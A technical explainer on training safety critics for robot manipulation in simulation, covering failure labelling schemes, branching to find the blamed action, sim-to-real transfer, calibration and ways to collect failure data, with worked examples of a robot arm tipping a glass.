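# Training robot safety critics on simulated failures and transferring them to real robots

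## What a safety critic is and why it is trained on simulated failures

A safety critic is a learned model that estimates whether a robot is about to cause a failure, such as a fall or a dropped object. It takes the robot's current situation and a possible next action as input, and outputs a number, usually the probability that the action will lead to a failure. A separate component can then block or change the action before the robot carries it out. The word "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. There, a critic is a model that scores another model's choices. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) applied the word to a model that predicts failures. Developers often train safety critics in a simulator because a critic needs many examples of failures.

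### A glass on a cluttered table

Suppose a robot arm has to reach past a drinking glass to fetch a jar from the back of a cluttered table, and it fails if the glass tips over. Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026) study almost this case in *Learning to Nudge*. One use they give for their method is a manipulator reaching for a glass at the back of a pantry, and they count an object as unsafe once it tilts past a set angle, which is 15 degrees in the run they illustrate.

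The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the arm's joint angles and speeds, the glass's position, tilt and weight, and the friction under it. An action is the command for the next instant, such as "move the gripper two centimetres left". The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the state from the observation, which is what the sensors return. A real arm has camera images and joint readings but no sensor for the friction under the glass. A simulator, a program that computes an approximate next state from the current state and an action, stores that friction value exactly. Roboticists call quantities that the simulator has but the real robot can't sense privileged information. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the nominal policy is the one that does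 the task itself, here fetching the jar.

The failure set contains the states that someone has chosen to count as unacceptable. A glass with a base 6 cm across and its centre of mass 6 cm up will rock back upright from a 15-degree lean and topples by itself only past about 27 degrees, so the 15-degree rule is cautious for that glass. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) used a looser threshold for upright blocks in a simulated task, counting a block as fallen only when it leaned about 33 degrees or more from vertical.

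A check of the failure set alone comes too late. In one sequence of bad actions that Nakamura and colleagues replayed, the blocks had fallen at step 28, but their model already marked the situation as beyond saving at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Legged robots have the same problem. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, point out that a slight foot scuff can leave a robot unable to recover several steps later. A critic has to look ahead. With *s* for the state, *a* for the action and π for the policy that takes over afterwards, it estimates

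$$p_{\text{fail}}(s,a)=\Pr(\text{a later state lies in the failure set}\mid s,\ a,\ \text{then }\pi).$$

How dangerous an action is depends on π, the policy the robot follows afterward. A nudge that leaves the glass leaning at 10 degrees is harmless if the arm then stops, but dangerous if it keeps pushing. Srinivasan and colleagues' critic estimates failure under a particular policy. The model of Nakamura and colleagues assumes the best possible actions from then on, so it estimates only whether failure can still be avoided. Ju and colleagues consider only a fixed number of future steps. A critic's output is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it estimates.

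### Collision checkers and anomaly detectors

Robots have long used a simpler safeguard, the collision checker, which tests whether the robot's shape overlaps or comes too near another shape at a given pose. A planner can run this test at every point along a path, but the test covers only geometry, not weight, friction or speed. That is enough when the robot must avoid all contact. On the cluttered table, however, the checker forbids a light touch that would slide the glass a centimetre, and it reports no problem when the arm has already let go of a glass that is toppling. Jin and colleagues argue that a home robot that strictly avoided collisions could reach nothing behind the first row of a pantry. In the block task of Nakamura and colleagues, the robot may touch, push and tilt the neighbouring blocks as long as they stay up.

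*RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, finds that the main hazard clutter adds is contact with objects outside the task, such as knocking over a bottle while carrying something else. Some of these contacts cause harm and most probably do not, but the two kinds cannot be distinguished by their geometry.

An anomaly detector instead learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train theirs on successful runs only. A model scores how much the current moment differs from those runs, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit computed from further successful runs. An advantage is that nobody has to collect failures or anticipate them. Xu and colleagues show a single policy for putting a square on a peg failing in six visibly different ways.

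But an unusual situation isn't necessarily dangerous. In one of their tests, the robot had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones, and it could still succeed. More importantly, the score that performed best in their experiments takes only the observation as input, not the planned action. A gentle push and a violent shove at the same glass would therefore get the same score until the consequences became visible. A safety critic is meant to distinguish between those two actions, so it needs training examples in which the glass fell.

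### Why the failures come from a simulator

Such examples accumulate slowly on hardware because a competent policy seldom fails. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a robot hand for a total of 13.3 hours, and the better of their two policies dropped its object only 16 times when it ran without a safety filter. A failure may also break a glass, and someone then has to clear and reset the table and review the recording to decide when things went wrong. Xu and colleagues describe collecting and annotating a comprehensive set of failures as slow, expensive and, in many real settings, infeasible.

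Researchers can collect real failures for one object on one table, especially if nothing breaks. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that gathered about 2,000 trajectories in roughly two hours, with a robot that reset its own task. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 real trajectories with an open bag of sweets, including 150 demonstrations that spilled the contents, and labelled the failures by hand. Collection becomes harder when the critic must cover glasses of every shape and weight on every kind of surface, and someone must reset the scene each time a glass falls to the floor.

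In a simulator, an engineer can freeze the scene with the gripper two centimetres from the glass, try fifty different motions from that same state, and record whether and when the tilt passed 15 degrees in each. On a real table, the first attempt disturbs the scene, so the other forty-nine start from a different state. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators can place objects at precise positions with preset velocities, which real set-ups cannot reproduce, and can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. They also note that setting scenes up this way can cause problems, because the resulting data can contain situations unlike any the deployed robot will meet.

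Srinivasan and colleagues note that learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states. They propose getting this experience where failure is tolerable, and their examples are simulation, slow motion, human supervision and records of past accidents.

Simulated labels are exact only for what the simulator computes. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) observe in *OopsieVerse* that most simulators don't compute damage. A simulator can get the tilt of a glass from its pose, but it can't label a crack unless someone adds a model that turns contact forces into damage, as they did.

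### From the simulator to the robot

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulator and the real robot in physics, sensing or scenes. Aljalbout and colleagues, who call it the reality gap, trace it to many causes, among them crude contact models, simplified collision shapes, idealised sensors and the assumption that motors respond instantly. In the glass example, a wrong friction value can be enough to mislabel a push. Suppose the arm pushes slowly against the glass at a height of 10 cm. If the base radius is 3 cm and we ignore friction at the fingertip, the glass slides when the friction coefficient between glass and table is below 0.3 and tips when it is above. A simulator set to 0.25 will label that push safe. On a real table with a coefficient of 0.35, the glass tips over, so every simulated label for that push is wrong.

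The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the developer draws the simulator's parameters at random during data collection instead of fixing them at a best guess. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal of training as the best average result over the distribution of these parameters. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the hope that a broad enough range of simulated worlds will include the real one. If the robot cannot sense friction, the critic has to average over it. When friction varies evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, the push at 10 cm tips the glass in half of the simulated scenes, so the critic's best output is 0.5. A push at 7.5 cm tips the glass only when friction is above 0.4, so the best output is 0.25. These probabilities depend on the range that the developer picked.

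Training across a range of nearly correct simulators does not guarantee safety either. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a small decision problem in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet a policy trained by plain domain randomisation still breaks the safety limit in the real environment, partly because the training averages cost across simulators. This counterexample is deliberately pathological and concerns policies rather than critics.

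Zero-shot transfer means using a model on the real robot with no training beyond the simulator. It can still depend on a good deal of real measurement. Chuang and colleagues transferred both their policies and their safety filter to the real hand this way, but before training anything, they measured the real system's delays and one of the hand's motors on a test bench, and built both into the simulator.

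### The pipeline from start to finish

For the glass, the first step is to define failure, such as a tilt above 15 degrees at any time in the next two seconds. A script then randomly generates a scene with a glass of some size and weight, some jars, a friction value and a camera position. It places the arm near the glass, carries out either the nominal policy's chosen action or a random variation on it, and lets the nominal policy continue for two seconds. The script labels the initial state-action pair 1 if the glass tilted more than 15 degrees and 0 otherwise.

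After collecting many thousands of pairs, the developer trains a neural network to predict the label from inputs that the real robot will also have. The developer then picks a threshold for the predicted failure probability, perhaps 0.1, by weighing missed failures against needless interruptions in simulated scenes kept out of training. On the robot, a safety filter queries the critic at every control step. If the predicted probability is below the threshold, the filter passes the nominal policy's action. Otherwise, it stops the arm or substitutes another action.

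Ju and colleagues built a recent version of this pipeline for a simulated four-legged robot. They label each state by whether the robot stays upright over the coming steps. Falls grow rare as the walking policy improves, so they store the unsafe samples separately and mix a fixed share of them into every round of training. They train several critics and give more weight to those with lower safety estimates. The filter changes an action only as much as needed to keep predicted safety from dropping too fast. Looking further ahead caught more delayed failures but made the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

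Their experiments, like those of Jin and colleagues, were run only in simulation, so neither study tests whether the critic works on a real robot. There is also no proof that it would. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety claims by whether they rest on formal guarantees, statistics or experiment, and places learned filters mostly in the experimental group.

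### Ranking and calibration

Trials on a real robot have to test whether a critic ranks actions correctly, rating the riskier push as more likely to fail than the gentler one. They also have to test whether its probabilities are accurate, which is called calibration. If the critic is calibrated, the glass tips in about one in five of the trials where the output is 0.2. A critic can rank actions well without being calibrated.

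If the two pushes are made in a real kitchen where the tables' friction coefficients are spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.5, the push at 10 cm tips the glass every time and the push at 7.5 cm tips it on two tables out of three. The critic still outputs 0.5 and 0.25, so it ranks the pushes correctly, but both values are far too low. A filter that picks the safest of several candidate actions would still choose the safer push. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would allow the push at 7.5 cm, which tips the glass two times in three.

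A misplaced threshold can greatly change how a robot behaves. In the block task, Nakamura and colleagues also ran a critic of the kind Srinivasan and colleagues introduced. When they lowered its threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of runs in which the robot neither toppled a block nor finished the job rose from 4 to 70 percent, while the share with a toppled block fell only from 28 to 22 percent. A critic whose outputs were twice as high as they should be would produce the same effect with the threshold still at 0.1.

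The critic can rank actions wrongly for other reasons. If the simulator models a wineglass as a plain cylinder, a gripper that passes through the free space beside the stem collides in simulation but touches nothing in reality, and the critic will score a harmless path as worse than a risky one. Changing the threshold can't correct that ranking. The two properties also require different numbers of trials to test. A handful of paired pushes at a plastic glass can expose a bad ranking, but showing with 95 percent confidence that a class of actions fails less than once in a hundred takes about 300 trials with no failures.

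## The failure labels a simulator must supply

A safety critic learns to reproduce the labels on its training examples, so a mistake in the labelling rule becomes a mistake in the critic. Developers choose among four main kinds of label: a binary event, a signed safety margin, a horizon label and a graded measure of damage. The differences are easiest to see on a single rollout (a recorded run of the simulator).

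The glass from the earlier example is 12 cm tall and stands on a table with enough friction that it tips instead of sliding. The simulator runs at 20 steps a second. The gripper moves toward the glass at 1 cm per step, 10 cm above the table, and needs 4 cm to stop. It touches the glass at step 37. Each centimetre of push then adds about 6 degrees of tilt, so the tilt is 12 degrees at step 39 and 18 degrees at step 40, which is over the 15-degree limit. The arm keeps moving, and the glass hits the table at step 47.

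| Step | Situation | Event | Distance margin | Tilt margin | Failure within 10 steps | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | gripper 8 cm away | 0 | 8 cm | 15° | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | gripper 7 cm away | 0 | 7 cm | 15° | 1 | 0 |
| 35 | 2 cm away, braking still works | 0 | 2 cm | 15° | 1 | 0 |
| 36 | 1 cm away, braking comes too late | 0 | 1 cm | 15° | 1 | 0 |
| 37 | first touch | 0 | 0 cm | 15° | 1 | 0 |
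| 39 | glass leans 12° | 0 | 0 cm | 3° | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | glass leans 18° | 1 | 0 cm | −3° | 1 | 0 |
| 47 | glass lands on its side | 1 | 4 cm | −75° | 1 | 40 |

### Events, margins and horizons

A binary event label is 1 when the current state lies in the failure set *F* and 0 otherwise:

$$c_t=\mathbf{1}[s_t\in F].$$

In their block task, Nakamura and colleagues labelled a state a failure if either of two red blocks had fallen. The simulator supplied each block's angle as privileged information, and a classifier then learned to predict the label from two camera views and the robot's joint readings. The labelling rule takes little computation and leaves little to dispute, but it gives step 36, when the arm can no longer stop in time, the same 0 as step 5. Some pipelines instead give the whole episode one label, 1 if any step failed, so step 5 gets a 1 although nothing had gone wrong yet.

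A safety margin replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. For tilt it is

$$\ell_{\text{tilt}}(s)=15^\circ-\theta(s),$$

where θ is the glass's angle from vertical. For obstacles, the usual choice is distance. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, train one safety critic for several two-armed robots of different shapes, and their margin is

$$h(s)=\min_{i}\, d(\text{part}_i,\ \text{obstacle}),$$

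where the parts include the robot's links and anything it is holding, and *d* is a signed distance that turns negative when two shapes overlap.

Unlike an event label, a margin distinguishes a near miss from a wide one, but it describes only the present moment. The distance at step 35 is 2 cm whether the gripper is parked there or closing at 20 cm a second. The tilt margin stays at 15 degrees until contact, when braking no longer helps. At step 47 the distance margin is positive again because the glass is lying on its side, 4 cm below the gripper. Distance suits tasks like those in CrossSafe, where touching the obstacle is itself the failure, but tilt is better for a robot that is allowed to nudge things.

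To look ahead, the developer can turn the margin into a safety value, the lowest margin still to come if the robot acts as well as possible:

$$V(s_t)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{k\ge 0}\ \ell(s_{t+k}).$$

If braking is the robot's only way to avoid failure, braking at step 35 leaves the glass leaning at 12 degrees, so the tilt-based value there is 3 degrees. At step 36 the value is −3 degrees. The sign changes at the step where failure becomes unavoidable, but the simulator does not record this value, so it has to be computed or learned.

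A horizon label is easier to get, because it needs only the recorded rollout:

$$y_t^{(H)}=\max_{1\le k\le H} c_{t+k}.$$

The label is 1 if a failure occurs within the next *H* steps. In this rollout, the failure occurs at step 40. With *H* = 10, the label switches to 1 at step 30, so it marks six states as dangerous even though braking would still have worked. With *H* = 3, it switches at step 37, one step after braking can no longer prevent the failure. The earlier pipeline's two-second window is 40 steps, which labels every state in this rollout 1. Only *H* = 4 matches the braking limit, and that value is specific to this arm and speed.

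Similar labels can train a model to detect failures rather than predict them. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) cuts simulated rollouts into separate ten-frame windows and labels a window as a failure if any of its frames contains a violation. A model trained on these windows would learn to recognise failures already under way, and could score well without predicting any.

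A richer label can improve a critic only slightly. Nakamura and colleagues compared two versions of their method on a simulated car that had to steer around a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. One version had the car's true state and an exact margin. The other had camera images, the car's heading and binary labels. Each version classified states as safe or doomed, and the first got 1.9 percent wrong while the second got 2.4 percent wrong. However, the car has only three state variables, and the training data covered them densely.

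### Graded damage

None of these labels measures how bad a failure is. OopsieVerse, the simulation framework of Balaji and colleagues, gives every object and the robot a health score that starts at 100 and falls as damage accumulates. For mechanical damage, the simulator first splits each contact force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration, which is large in impacts, and a component across it, which is large when something squeezes the part without moving it. With the totals written as $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$, the damage in one step is

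$$d_{\text{mech}}=\Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp-E,\ 0).$$

*E* is the load the part can take unharmed, Λ is how fast damage builds up above that load, and α and β set the part's sensitivity to knocks and squeezing, respectively. An object's health is that of its least healthy part. Damage from heat, cold and liquid follows similar formulas, with a temperature range or an amount of liquid in place of the load limit. OopsieVerse supports two simulators, but only one models heat and liquids, so the other can report only mechanical damage.

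Suppose the glass tolerates 20 newtons, loses one health point per newton beyond that, and lands with a load of 60 newtons. It loses 40 points at step 47 and none before then, because leaning at 18 degrees involves no large force. A glass that topples onto a folded towel may lose no points, even if its juice runs across the table. But the damage score does include harm from a gripper crushing an upright glass, which the tilt label leaves out.

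Damage also comes later than the mistake that causes it. Balaji and colleagues cleaned their training data by removing individual time steps when the next eight steps brought too much damage, which is in effect a horizon label on health. On the glass rollout, that rule would remove steps from 39 onward but keep step 35, where the arm failed to brake. They acknowledge that a small window makes the filter short-sighted. Another of their filters discards every episode in which any object's health drops below 95.

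They tested only the episode filter on a real robot. They trained two policies in simulation, one on demonstrations from operators who had no damage display and one on a larger set after filtering. A Franka arm then ran each policy 20 times. Half the runs involved placing a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects, and half involved pouring water near a laptop. Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 runs to 3, while completed tasks rose only from 14 to 15. They call the fall in unsafe runs a 60 percent reduction, but it is a reduction of 60 percentage points, or 80 percent.

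The result is encouraging for damage labels, with some reservations. People judged the real outcomes by eye, since a real bottle has no health score. The filtered set also included demonstrations from operators who had watched live health bars, so the result can't be attributed to the filter alone. And the experiment tested a policy that had learned from safer examples, not whether a critic can predict damage before it happens.

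### Which action knocked the glass over

Suppose a failure occurs at step 40, when the arm could no longer have stopped in time. An earlier action caused it. Finding that action is what reinforcement learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. A recorded rollout can't solve this problem because it contains only the actions the robot took. A simulator can solve it by branching, which means trying several actions from the same saved state.

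Restore the glass rollout at step 35 and brake, and the glass stops at 12 degrees, within the limit. Restore it again and keep moving for one more step, and the glass reaches 18 degrees, a failure under the 15-degree rule, even if the arm brakes from then on. At step 36 both branches fail. A score for how much an action is to blame follows directly:

$$b(s,a)=\hat p_{\text{fail}}(s,a)-\min_{a'}\hat p_{\text{fail}}(s,a').$$

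Here $\hat p_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of branches that fail when a braking controller takes over after an action. The score for moving on is 1 at step 35 and 0 at every other step, because before step 35 the arm still had time to stop, and after it the arm had no good option left.

The answer changes if the nominal policy takes over again after the trial action. Braking for a single step then only delays the fall, because the policy resumes its path through the glass. Every action therefore scores 0, and the whole path is at fault. Both answers are correct, but they train different critics, and a critic meant to trigger an emergency stop needs training branches that end in one.

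Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, used branching to check a method of locating failures that needs less computation. They studied vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. For 192 failed rollouts, they reset the simulator 16 to 32 times at each state they examined, let the policy continue, and estimated how often it recovered. They put the point of failure where that rate crossed 50 percent. The simpler method divides a task into phases, such as reaching, grasping, carrying and placing, and assigns the failure to the last phase the robot entered. It placed the failure too early in 14.1 percent of rollouts and too late in 7.8 percent.

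That is a decent record for a label that needs no extra simulation. The branching estimates are themselves noisy, however. With 16 branches and a true recovery rate of one half, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points. The estimates also become outdated when the policy changes. Further training moved the policy's point of no return 31 steps later, so states labeled "lost" under the old policy could be recoverable under the new one.

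One successful branch is enough to show that a state is recoverable, but fifty failed branches don't prove that it is lost, because a motion that wasn't tried might succeed. At step 36, for example, the arm might still save the glass by lifting over it, which a test of braking alone would miss. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately produced the same error with their simulated car by leaving right turns out of the training data. The filter then marked states as unsafe if escape required a right turn.

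Computation also limits the method. Trying 50 actions at each of 40 states and following each for 40 steps takes 80,000 simulator steps for one short rollout. If the chance of rescue only falls as the rollout goes on, the developer can use binary search and test about six states, which takes 12,000 steps.

### What the simulator has to expose

Each kind of label requires different quantities from the simulator:

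- Tilt and distance labels need the pose of every object, along with its shape.
- Contact labels need a list of which bodies touch at each step.
- Damage labels need contact forces and, for some materials, temperature and liquid.
- Branching needs a complete copy of the simulator's state, including velocities and the state of the motors and controllers.

The label also depends on which object is touched, because the same touch may be harmless to a cereal box and a failure for a wine bottle. In the language-conditioned study, Tabbara and colleagues give the critic a written rule such as "avoid the wine bottle", and the label changes with the rule. A frame counts as a failure if the arm touches the named object, if something the arm holds or has pushed touches it, or if the object has toppled. Logging only contacts between the robot and the bottle would miss cases where the robot pushes a carton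 into the bottle and knocks it over.

Tabbara and colleagues know of no manipulation dataset with enough ground truth to label single frames or short clips reliably as safe or unsafe under a given rule, so they built their own from 5,000 simulated rollouts. Of these, 88.6 percent contain at least one violation. For each step, the dataset records the robot's joints and action, the pose of every object in the task, what the gripper holds, and the distance from the robot to a milk carton, a wine bottle and a book.

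Those records are enough for tilt, distance and horizon labels, but they lack contact forces and the full simulator state. Computing OopsieVerse-style damage or branching from an arbitrary frame therefore requires rerunning the simulation. Existing datasets have this gap partly because these quantities were not saved, even though the simulator had them at the time.

Complete information doesn't guarantee a good critic. In one task, a simulated arm without a filter collided in 76 percent of runs while moving a block past named obstacles. A single critic for all the written rules, trained on exact distances and given exact object positions, cut collisions to 46 percent of runs, but task success fell from 100 to 60 percent. Faulty labels and poor vision can't explain the remaining collisions.

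### Wrong labels from contacts and thresholds

Simplified collision shapes are one source of wrong labels. CrossSafe (Tabbara et al.) encloses the robot in spheres and the obstacle in a box, and notes that the margin can turn negative without physical contact. If the gripper's spheres extended 1.5 cm beyond its surface, the glass rollout would show a collision at step 36, when the gripper was still 1 cm from the glass. That error is on the cautious side, but a simplified shape that leaves out a thin part produces missed collisions.

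For evaluation, Tabbara and colleagues counted contacts detected by the simulator instead of overlaps between the simplified shapes, so padding errors did not affect the results. The filter lowered the collision rate from 64.1 percent to 39.8 percent on robots it had trained with and to 49.8 percent on one it had not. All trials were in simulation.

Simulated forces are less reliable than simulated distances. A physics engine often computes an impact as an impulse, a sudden change in momentum, so the force depends on the length of the time step. An impulse of 0.06 newton-seconds is 30 newtons over a 2-millisecond step and 60 newtons over a 1-millisecond step. With a damage limit of 40 newtons, the same impact would be labeled harmful only at the shorter step. Two objects that overlap when the scene loads can also spring apart with a large force before the robot has moved. Tabbara and colleagues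 guard against this by rejecting overlapping layouts and letting each scene settle for ten steps before recording.

Thresholds can produce wrong labels even when the physics is right. The 15-degree rule suits the glass but not a vase with a base 4 cm across and its centre of mass 12 cm up. Past about 9.5 degrees, that vase falls without further pushing, so the rule would label it safe at 12 degrees when it was already falling. A better rule would use a fraction of each object's tipping angle, which the simulator can calculate from its base and centre of mass. OopsieVerse has the same problem on a larger scale, because users must enter limits for each object or part by hand.

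Chen and colleagues tested how much such choices affect their phase labels by scaling the thresholds between phases by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The labels' agreement with the branching test fell from about 78 percent of cases to 66.2 percent.

### Labels from a vision-language model

Some failures are hard to write as a formula, such as leaving a cup too near the edge of a table. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, could label such failures directly from simulated frames. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of these models on 500 simulated frames, half of them failures. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2 percent of the safe frames but only 56.4 percent of the failures. Several others labelled nearly every frame safe. A critic trained on such labels would learn to treat many collisions as safe, and the researchers used simulator distances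 instead for their own filter.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) gets more out of a vision-language model by asking it narrower questions. For navigation tasks, the model scores each frame from 0 to 1 on five points, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room remains to manoeuvre. A weighted sum of these scores gives the frame's severity. *ShieldVLA* then fits a simple logistic curve that converts severity into a margin, using one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. Every frame gets its episode's label, so this method also has the attribution problem, and the fit counts the harmless opening seconds of a bad run as unsafe.

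They compared this margin with a plain collision label, +1 for safe and −5 for a collision, and kept the rest of training the same. In the results below, success means reaching the goal without any violation, and safety cost is the average total of violations per run.

| Simulated task | Success, collision label | Success, model's margin | Cost, collision label | Cost, model's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
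| Wheeled robot navigation | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi write that the collision label makes task performance collapse in three of the four tasks, but their results support this in only two. In household navigation the gap is 0.03, no larger than the variation between training runs, and in fetching the collision label did better. Where the model's margin clearly raised success, it also more than doubled the safety cost. The graded signal seems to have usefully reduced the robots' excess caution without making them safer.

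The comparison also changes both the source and the form of the label, since the simulator's label is binary and the vision-language model's is continuous. A separate test on a simulated car comes closer to isolating the effect of the source. Success was 0.38 and cost was 1.13 with the exact distance from the simulator, compared with 0.32 and 1.30 with the vision-language model's estimate, a difference small enough to be chance.

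## Collecting random and targeted state-action pairs

Once developers have a labelling rule, they choose which situations and actions to simulate. Random collection samples from the whole range the robot is likely to meet. Targeted collection selects cases where failure is likely or the outcome is uncertain. Targeted collection supplies most of the useful failures, but a critic trained only on targeted data handles everyday actions badly and outputs misleading probabilities.

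### How random collection works

The collection script described earlier draws a scene, a starting state and an action at random, simulates what follows and stores the labelled pair. A simple way to draw a starting state is to run the nominal policy for a random number of steps. The action can be anything the arm can do, or the nominal policy's action with random noise added. The script should also store the scene's settings, such as the friction value, because the developer may need them to correct for uneven sampling.

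A hand and an object placed at random rarely form a grasp, so Chuang and colleagues generated 100,000 grasps for each object, expanded them to 500,000 that densely cover the space above the palm, and removed those in which the hand and object overlapped. That left at least 422,000 starting grasps per object. Each training episode began with a random one of these grasps and a random wrist angle, and the simulator gave the object random pushes.

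When they trained their safety filter, they also added noise to the task policy's actions. They drew a new noise level for each episode, so some episodes followed the policy closely and others strayed from it. Leaving the noise out made no significant difference in simulation, but their filter learns a correction to the action rather than a failure score. A critic probably needs the noise more, because if the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the training data never contain two actions from that state to compare.

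Random data cover everyday situations well and can contain failures that nobody anticipated. They also reflect how often failures occur in the simulator. If 1 percent of ordinary actions lead to failure there, about 1 percent of the state-action pairs are labeled as failures.

### Why random data contain few useful failures

That 1 percent is realistic. In simulation, Chuang and colleagues' policy dropped a rubber duck on 9.1 percent of its goals when it ran without a filter. Each goal lasted up to 10 seconds, or 200 control steps, so a drop occurred about once in 2,100 steps. A one-second horizon label marks the 20 steps before each drop, which is about 1 percent of all steps. A set of 100,000 consecutive pairs would then contain about 950 failure labels, but they would come from only about 48 drops, and the 20 pairs before each drop would be nearly identical.

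Machine learning researchers call this problem class imbalance. A critic that always outputs 0 is right 99 percent of the time. Networks learn from small batches of examples. A random batch of 256 would contain fewer than three failures on average, and one batch in 13 would contain none.

The imbalance grows as the policy improves, and Ju and colleagues warn that a critic trained on increasingly safe data can forget failures it once predicted correctly. Many of the collected failures also don't help the critic learn which actions to avoid. For example, a glass already leaning at 40 degrees will fall whatever the arm does.

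Random search can fail to find any failures in a very reliable system. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of a driving policy worth deploying only if it fails less than once in 100 million miles. It also reports that finding even one failure by random testing can take more resources than training the policy.

### Starting near known hazards

A simple remedy is to start where failures happen. The developer can put the glass 1 cm from the edge of the table, or start with the gripper touching the glass, and then draw actions at random as before.

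Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, went further and trained their safety critic on deliberate failures before the robot began to learn its task. In a maze, for example, the data included a few controlled runs into the walls, which did not have to show the task succeeding. The critic then kept learning from the robot's own experience.

Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many task successes per constraint violation as the next best method in simulation, and three times as many on a physical robot. It also used a separate recovery policy, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the early failures.

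*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to choose the hazards. The developer lists everything worth protecting, then the ways each item could be harmed, and then a chain of events that would cause each harm. A simulator produces thousands of labeled variations of each chain to use as training data.

In one example, a humanoid robot puts a can on a table in a kindergarten. The can could fall and hurt a child, for instance if the robot places it 2 cm from the edge and a running child bumps the table. The developer builds the classroom in simulation and varies the table's size, the can's weight and the lighting. The label for each placement records whether the can stands more than 10 cm from the edge.

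That label shows only whether the robot broke a rule. To train a safety critic, the simulation should also include the bump and record whether the can falls, because a squat can might stay put at 5 cm while a tall one topples and rolls off from 12 cm. Odinokov and Yavorskiy report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how much their list improves on a developer's intuition. The data will also omit any hazard that isn't on the list.

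### Perturbing successful runs

The developer can also generate failures from successful runs, since many of them come close to failing. The developer can restart the simulation from a saved state in such a run and change the action or nudge the glass. These starting states are realistic because the policy reached them.

The size of the change strongly affects how often a run produces a failure. Suppose the gripper passes the glass with 3 cm to spare, and the script shifts the whole path sideways by a random distance. The gripper reaches the glass in about one run in 740 if the shift has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and in about one run in 15 if it is 2 cm.

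Independent noise at each step has less effect than a constant error of the same size, because the independent errors partly cancel. Over 25 steps, independent errors of 2 mm typically add up to a shift of 1 cm, while a constant error of 2 mm adds up to 5 cm. A policy that corrects its own course reduces the effect of the noise further. The script therefore usually has to hold a disturbance for several steps to make a good policy fail.

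### Searching for the boundary

Near the boundary between success and failure, a small change in the action changes the label. Pairs from this region are the most useful for teaching a critic to separate safe actions from dangerous ones.

The developer can use bisection to find where a single number, such as the length of a push, begins to cause failure. In the earlier rollout, each centimetre of push added about 6 degrees of tilt, so the glass reached the 15-degree limit after 2.5 cm. The script starts with the range 0 to 8 cm, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the outcome changes. Five trials narrow the range to 2.5 mm. Bisection works here only if pushing further never makes the glass safe again.

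Bisection becomes impractical when many properties of a scene vary together. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, a single-author report from the company AgentAI, uses a two-stage search instead. It looks for simulated scenes in which a scripted controller sometimes fails to pick up and place an object. Eight parameters vary, including friction, the object's mass and size, and the number of obstacles. For a Franka arm, the algorithm is:

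1. Draw 10,000 scenes spread evenly over the full range of every parameter. Run each one and record success or failure.
2. Divide the range of each of the five continuous parameters into ten equal bins, and compute the success rate in each bin.
3. Keep the bins with a success rate between 30 and 70 percent. The parameter's new range runs from the lowest of these bins to the highest. If no bin qualifies, use a range chosen in advance.
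4. Draw 10,000 more scenes from the narrowed ranges, with at least one obstacle in each. Take 30 percent of them from scenes with friction below 0.3 and an object of at least half a kilogram, where early results showed the success rate changing fastest.
5. Fit a model that predicts failure from the scene's parameters, using all 20,000 runs.

Kim also ran the first stage 10,000 times on a second arm, for a total of 20,000 uniform runs and 10,000 boundary runs. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

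The Franka controller succeeded in 33.3 percent of the uniform runs and 63.9 percent of the boundary runs. Adding the boundary runs raised the risk model's AUC from 0.754 to 0.780. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

This gain is small, and it may come from having twice as much data rather than from the targeting. Kim describes a comparison between models trained on 20,000 runs each, but reports only 10,000 uniform runs for the Franka and gives the same 0.754 for a model trained on those alone. A third score, 0.760 for sampling only near the boundary, is an estimate.

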